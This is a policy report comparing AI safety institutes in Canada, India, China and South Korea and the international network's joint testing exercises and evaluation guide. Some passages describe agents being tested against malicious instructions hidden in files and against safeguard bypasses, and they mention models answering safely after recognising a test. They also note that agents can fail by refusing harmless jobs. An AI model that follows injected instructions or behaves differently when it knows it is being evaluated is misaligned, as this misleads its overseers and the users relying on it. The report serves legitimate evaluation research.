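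The CIFAR branch awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025 (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). Ten received one-year grants of C$100,000, each of which can support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The other two, both networks, received C$700,000 each. In February 2026 CIFAR committed another C$1 million to four projects in the Alignment Project, a British-led fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Each of the four receives up to C$165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

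Fifteen months after the institute began, these awards add up to C$3.4 million, about an eighth of CIFAR's share. New programmes often start slowly, and the total leaves out running costs, but CIFAR will have to spend faster to use its share within five years.

Canada's research subjects are broader than those of the British and American bodies. CKPG Today's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* (2025) mentions misinformation, autonomous systems and a project led by Yoshua Bengio on the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions. Bengio's project matters for testing because a model can give a safe answer for a bad reason, such as having recognised the test. Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks* describes one network that studies how AI systems treat people who speak different dialects, and another that studies how courts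 can protect themselves from synthetic evidence. Britain's institute no longer studies bias, so Canada is filling part of a gap that its allies have left.

The directors initially ruled out work on AI's environmental impact and prioritized known and emerging risks over the possibility that a far more intelligent system might threaten humanity's survival (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). CIFAR moved closer to studying that possibility when it joined the Alignment Project a year later.

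Professors with research grants can publish results that embarrass a company or a minister, and much of their work needs only models that anyone can use. But a government that must find out within a week whether a new model can break into a power station cannot rely on a one-year grant. That job falls to the National Research Council's branch, whose results are much less visible.

Canada's proposed AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems. It lapsed with every other unfinished bill when the prime minister suspended Parliament in January 2025. The institute survived because it had never depended on the bill, but it lost a future regulator that could have acted on its findings. A Canadian researcher who discovers a dangerous flaw can publish it or tell the developer but has no AI regulator to report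 it to, and a company that refuses to cooperate breaks no AI statute. By the time the first grants came out, governments in many countries had become more interested in getting people to use AI than in restraining it.

### India: a hub that hands out projects

India announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. The institute has no statute and belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme with a five-year budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (about 104 billion rupees). According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the minister presented the institute together with more than 18,000 processors for AI developers. Safety was therefore one part of a plan to build an industry.

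In the "hub and spoke" model, the ministry's programme is the hub. It announces a theme, universities and companies propose projects, and a committee chooses among them. The chosen teams, or spokes, do the technical work. IndiaAI says the institute should do "indigenous" research and find approaches to safety that suit developing countries. There is a good case for this, because if a model gives sound medical advice in English but dangerous advice in Bhojpuri, a test written in English in California will probably miss the problem. India has the speakers and the universities to find such failures.

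The first group of eight projects included work on machine unlearning (removing what a model learned from particular data without retraining it), bias, privacy and tools for auditing algorithms. The Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament, received the list in December 2024, when the government was still consulting on what the institute should be. A second call that month drew more than 400 proposals, of which the committee selected five, according to AI Spectrum India's *India selects five nationwide projects to strengthen safe and trusted AI*. These projects cover deepfakes, forensic analysis, bias and the security of generative AI. Both calls went out before the minister announced the institute, so its projects so far are mostly inherited.

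Tech Observer lists Saakshya, a system that uses several AI agents to detect deepfakes, as one of the five. Its usefulness will depend on its error rates, which someone has to measure. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fake videos and wrongly flags 2% of real ones, and one video in a thousand is fake. Among 100,000 videos, it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes but also flag 1,998 real videos, so more than 95% of its alarms would be false. A police force that knew only the 95% detection rate would trust the tool far too much. An institute could prevent this by publishing both error rates, measured on videos the developers had never seen.

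India hosted the AI summit of February 2026. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) traces how the summits moved from safety towards the broader effects of AI, which India grouped under people, planet and progress. The Indian institute's output since then has been modest. In the second half of March, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) still described its tools and frameworks, which cover ten themes, as under development. The institute is not known to have tested an unreleased frontier model, and none of its texts is known to have reached SC 42.

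India's institute does not regulate anyone, so a developer that ignores it faces no penalty. Other Indian laws do require online platforms to remove misinformation and deepfakes, and the government can prosecute platforms that fail to do so. A good detector from one of the institute's projects could help both the platforms and the prosecutors.

### China: a network of existing organisations

At the end of 2024, China had no national AI safety institute. Beijing and Shanghai had set up local laboratories for AI safety and governance, and several state-backed groups were testing models. *AI Safety in China*, a review of that year by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, counted more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations.

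The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared in February 2025, just before the Paris summit. The founding members fall into three groups, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
- the state-backed laboratories Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Lab and Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
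- two think tanks close to the government, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Center for Information Industry Development.

CnAISDA's Chinese name uses the word "network", which is more accurate than "association". AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, and that Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT evaluate AI systems. CnAISDA mainly brings these organisations together and represents them abroad. Foreign governments that want to discuss AI risks with Chinese experts now have a much clearer point of contact than before.

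It is unclear how far CnAISDA speaks for the Chinese state. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), the government appeared to have put it forward as its equivalent of an institute. Concordia AI noted that CnAISDA claimed official backing but that no official had yet endorsed it in public. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) credits leading Chinese experts with building it. That July, CnAISDA hosted the first plenary on safety at the World AI Conference, which Premier Li Qiang opened. At the plenary, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction (Concordia AI's *Special Edition*). The government clearly tolerates CnAISDA and finds it useful, but that does not amount to a mandate.

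CnAISDA cannot compel a company to submit a model, but its members can test Chinese open-weight models without asking the developers, as the British and American bodies do.

### TC260 and standards that regulators use

China's binding rules for companies come from a separate body, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee that works under the regulator's guidance, explains how to follow them.

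Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require a security assessment, and a filing with the regulator, for generative AI services that could influence public opinion. In February 2024 TC260 published a technical document that sets out how companies should carry out the assessment. A company must prepare questions its model should refuse and others it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first kind and no more than 5% of the second.

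NIST, Japan and Singapore avoid setting passing scores like these. These scores make results easy to compare, and the second limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. But the list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values", so a high score partly measures political obedience. The test would not show whether the model can break into a computer network.

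The document was only guidance at first, but a company that ignored it risked having its filing rejected. In 2025 it became a recommended national standard. The same year, China introduced a regulation requiring labels on AI-generated content and a mandatory standard for those labels. Formally, a Chinese company may depart from a recommended standard, as a European company may from a harmonised one, but it has little reason to do so because the regulator that guides the committee also reads the filing.

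Chinese companies face detailed requirements about what a chatbot may say, but TC260 gives them mostly advice about more distant dangers, such as losing control of a model. Its AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, which Concordia AI notes is not a formal standard, calls for research on explaining models' decisions, tracking and sharing reports of safety incidents, and international cooperation on standards.

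CnAISDA has no authority over TC260. Any influence it has on standards would come through its members, some of which both develop standards and test models. This could be efficient, because a laboratory that finds a weakness in a test can suggest a correction to the committee that wrote it, but outsiders cannot easily check whether that happens.

### Legal footing and working capacity

| | South Korea | Canada | India | China |
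|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | Government decision and budget | Government programme | Founded by its members |
| Access to models | Memorandum with OpenAI | Mostly public models for the funded research | Partnerships on particular projects | Left to each member |
| Main output | An evaluation system under construction | Academic research | Detection and auditing tools | Members' evaluations, international dialogue |
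| Route to standards | Develops test criteria for the ministry | No known text | No known text | Members' own standards work |
| If a company refuses to be tested | The institute cannot force it, though the ministry can inspect | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing from CnAISDA, but the regulator can reject a filing |

South Korea's institute has the firmest legal basis of any outside the EU, but Britain's has far more resources and no statute. Legislators who want a strong institute should therefore settle its budget and pay scales as well as its name. In November 2025 Australia, which also had no AI statute, announced an institute inside its industry department.

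A distributed network is quick and cheap to set up because its members already have staff and laboratories. France took the same approach in early 2025 with INESIA, which coordinates existing public bodies instead of replacing them. Tests that need secrecy are harder for a network to run. A developer might trust one government laboratory with an unreleased model but is unlikely to send it to eight organisations, some of them universities with students from many countries. A network could get around this by naming one member to hold such models for the others, but neither India nor China is known to have done so.

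China's example also suggests that guidance can matter without passing through an independent standards body. TC260's advice took effect almost at once because a regulator was ready to use it. The drawback is that nobody outside the government can easily object when a standard requires the wrong thing. South Korea could get some of the speed without that drawback if its ministry used the institute's test criteria to judge companies' safety reports and published the criteria for comment first. The grace period could end as early as January 2027, and the ministry will then need people who can judge how careful a report is.

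## The international network of institutes

Nine countries and the European Union belong to an international network of AI safety institutes. The network has run three large joint testing exercises and published one guide. The members designed the exercises mainly to compare testing methods, so the results revealed little about new dangers. They did show that laboratories can easily get different scores from the same model.

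### A forum without a treaty

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes started in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had joined the Seoul agreement that preceded the network, according to the Centre for Future Generations, but they are not members in their own right. Kenya is a member, although it had not joined the Seoul agreement.

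China and India are the largest countries outside the network. India announced its institute two months after the network's launch and was still not listed as a member in July 2026.

The mission statement describes a "forum" for work on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. It contains no voting rule, budget or legal duty, and it qualifies many of its plans with "as appropriate". NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, but this did not give the network a budget of its own.

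The members seem to decide by consensus. They publish what they agree on and list the rest as open questions. The Centre for Future Generations suggested in 2024 that unequal funding might give some institutes more influence. So far, willingness to do the work has mattered more than money. Singapore has far less money than Britain but has led or helped to lead all three exercises.

### The name without "safety"

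The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became the coordinator, a role that includes leading work on best-practice documents. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to the network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. It also argued that good measurement builds public trust, which helps people adopt AI.

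The trade publication MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*. The British and American institutes had both dropped the word from their own names earlier that year. The new name describes the network's output fairly well, since the network was already working mostly on methods of measurement. It fits the mission statement less well, since that began with the risks of advanced AI and how to minimise harm.

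### Three joint exercises

| | San Francisco, November 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | Vancouver, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members taking part | 3 (Singapore, UK, US) | 9 (all except the US) | 9 (all except the US) |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two for each set of tasks, unnamed |
| Tasks | Public tests of maths, reading and languages | Harmful requests in ten languages | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and hacking exercises |

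**San Francisco.** The three institutes chose old benchmarks because they wanted to compare their procedures and did not expect to learn much about the model. One was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their scores differed by more than five percentage points.

The institutes compared code and logs and found that their scores differed because of how each program picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long an answer it allowed. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, almost the same as the American 96.4%. About three-fifths of the mistakes Singapore had first recorded therefore came from the test rather than the model, which an institute working alone might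 never have noticed.

British, Singaporean and American testers got different scores for the same model on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, because they prompted it differently, not because of errors. The British testers gave it basic instructions and got a score of 73.3. The Singaporean testers added four examples and got 77.5. The American testers wrote detailed instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning and got 82.7. If a regulator required a score of 80, the model would pass only with the American prompt.

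Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the Paris exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The members translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. In the full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Results in other languages stayed within about 10–15% of the English ones, and both models did worse on privacy in English than in their best non-English language.

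Literal translation caused problems. Software that translated prompts into Cantonese kept switching to Mandarin. The Canadian testers then judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts no longer described any misuse.

An AI grader also marked every answer, and people checked its marks. They disagreed with it on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Typically, the model had given a warning followed by harmful information, and the grader had passed the answer because of the warning. For instance, one user asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair and got practical advice along with a suggestion to consult a lawyer. These disagreement rates are larger than many of the differences between languages, so a laboratory that relied on the grader alone could report a safety gap that doesn't exist or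 miss a real one.

The Vancouver exercise tested agents in two parts. Singapore led the part on fraud and data leaks, which gave the agents 156 tasks per language and a set of simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal, some hid a malicious instruction in a file, and others were innocent but easy to mishandle, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for the larger model and 23% for the smaller one.

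These rates mix safety with competence, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless job or could not use the tools. Incompetence can also make an agent look safe. Both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian testers suspect that the agents were just worse at following instructions in Farsi. If so, the agents will become less safe as their Farsi improves. The French testers concluded that an overall pass rate is very hard to interpret and that each type of task needs its own rate.

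Agents proved harder to grade than answers. The two AI graders disagreed with human annotators on 15–36% and 23–41% of tasks, depending on the language. Both were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin they were stricter than the annotators.

Britain led the hacking tests, which it ran with Australia and the EU AI Office. The three gave two models 119 exercises, with ten attempts at each, and varied one setting at a time. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) presents the office's role as a contribution of technical expertise.

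- Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no clear effect. Agents that lost one tool usually did the same job with another.
- Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on the easier exercises by 39%. The other model hardly changed. (The closing advice in the report swaps the two models by mistake.)
- Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes.
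- The uncertainty in the scores shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

The result on token limits looks inconsistent with the British institute's finding that more computing time raises scores, but one of these models spent its extra tokens repeating failed plans, and the other often gave up early. Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models may make better use of a higher token limit.

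The testers also found faults in the exercises. The instructions for one task gave the wrong name for a file the agent had to open, which ruined four of ten attempts. Signs of problems with the test environment appeared in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. Agents could often get around these problems, but the scores probably understate what the models could do.

### What the members agree on

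In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement, which appear in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Most are too general to violate, such as having clear objectives and making the main findings easy to understand. A few are specific enough for a laboratory to act on, such as reading transcripts to check for errors, reporting estimates of uncertainty, and describing each evaluation separately, including what the testers did to get the model's best performance.

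The network's first guide followed in July. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks, and it is much more specific. Evaluators should:

- check an AI grader against human judgement on a representative sample;
- start with small runs, and only then pay for the full test;
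- keep complete logs of both the model and the grader, and record the model version, the company serving it, the settings and the version of the code;
- report whether the model's safeguards were on or off.

Evaluators who tune their prompts to raise the score may end up with prompts that work only on the questions used for tuning. The guide therefore recommends dividing the questions into a handful for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. Nobody should look at the final set until tuning is over.

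Splitting a small benchmark this way avoids a biased score but makes the score less precise. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use 3 for experiments, 150 for tuning and 47 for the result. A score of 80% on 47 questions has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, compared with less than 6 on all 200. The guide treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that a large benchmark does not need so much tuning data.

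The guide would have prevented several of the problems in the joint exercises, but it leaves out the tests that governments most need: attacks on safeguards, studies of uplift, and measurements of how likely a model is to misbehave. It also refers readers elsewhere for most of what is specific to agents.

The members completed the guide around the time of their July meeting in Seoul, held alongside a machine-learning conference. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that they plan further guidance, particularly on agents. Three members also addressed questions that the network had left open in February. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems rather than models, and France about priorities when money is short. Canada argued for being as open as possible about methods, except for details that could help an attacker, such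 as hacking datasets. The other members have not adopted these views.

### Getting from the guide to a standard

No standards body has voted on the network's guide, so national bodies have no duty to adopt it and auditors cannot certify anyone against it. Ten governments can recommend a method to countries and companies outside the network, but those outsiders had no vote on the text.

The network would also find it hard to propose a standard in its own name, because category A liaison with ISO and IEC requires a legal entity and the mission statement created only a forum. Each institute can instead work through its national standards body, as Japan's institute does, and the European Commission already has liaison status with SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI.

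The American route looks the most promising. The network's guide builds on AI 800-2, NIST's draft guide to benchmarks, and refers to it throughout. In May 2026 NIST also assigned a task group in its AI consortium to work on its zero draft on testing. If that draft includes the rule about separate questions for tuning, the rule could reach SC 42 without the network submitting anything.

The guide could gain some legal weight sooner in Europe. The EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations of the most capable models to be reproducible and valid, but gives little detail on how to achieve this. A company that followed the network's guide could cite it as evidence that its evaluations meet the requirement, and the AI Office, as a member of the network, would find it awkward to reject the method.

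### American leadership and common methods

That prospect is uncomfortable for Washington. The US centre's mandate includes guarding against foreign rules that burden American companies, and the AI Office is questioning two American companies about their agents. Any method the centre helps to improve could be used in a European investigation.

In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American government openly hopes the network will lead to practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and promises to keep advocating for US interests.

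There is less conflict here than the language suggests, at least for automated benchmarks. American developers would rather face one testing method than ten, and the common method is largely American. The other members lose little by accepting the common method, because keeping logs and checking a grader don't depend on distinctively American values.

Members are more likely to disagree about what a result means. In 2024 they planned to work on shared approaches to interpreting test results, but the 2026 guide excludes interpretation. This probably made the guide easier to agree on. It also means the EU and the United States could run the same test, get the same score and still disagree about whether to restrict the model.

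A common method does not give the network's members the same access to models. The British institute, which coordinates the network, lost early access to new American models because of a White House request in September 2026. The network has no rule against such requests.

### Should China join?

Members can already test Chinese open-weight models, but they cannot make Chinese laboratories use the same test methods. If Shanghai AI Lab and the British institute used the same settings and exchanged logs, each could check the other's claims, as three members did with the maths problems. The network has graded Mandarin answers without an institute from mainland China taking part. Chinese membership would also partly answer Fort's objection that standards written by the Seoul signatories would lack legitimacy.

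There are serious practical objections to admitting China. The United States joined the network to counter China's influence, and might share less or leave if China became a member. It is unclear who would represent China, because its network, CnAISDA, has no public mandate from the state. The governments would also struggle to agree on what counts as harm, since the Chinese test for chatbots includes violations of "core socialist values". Material from hacking tests could help an attacker, which is a reason to share it only within a small group of allies.

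Most of these objections apply to full membership and are much weaker against a joint exercise like the one in San Francisco. That exercise used a public model and public questions, so there was little to steal, and participants did not need to agree on what was harmful. China could take part in a similar exercise without joining the network.

Finlay (2026), head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, proposes in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that the institutes' work be linked to the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 researchers that all 193 member states established. Finlay wants a more global understanding of what evaluators should measure and how. The link would give countries such as China and India a say without giving them the network members' test material. A panel answering to so many governments would probably be too slow to settle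 the details of testing an agent. It could more usefully advise on which risks are worth testing for and leave the test settings and graders to the institutes.
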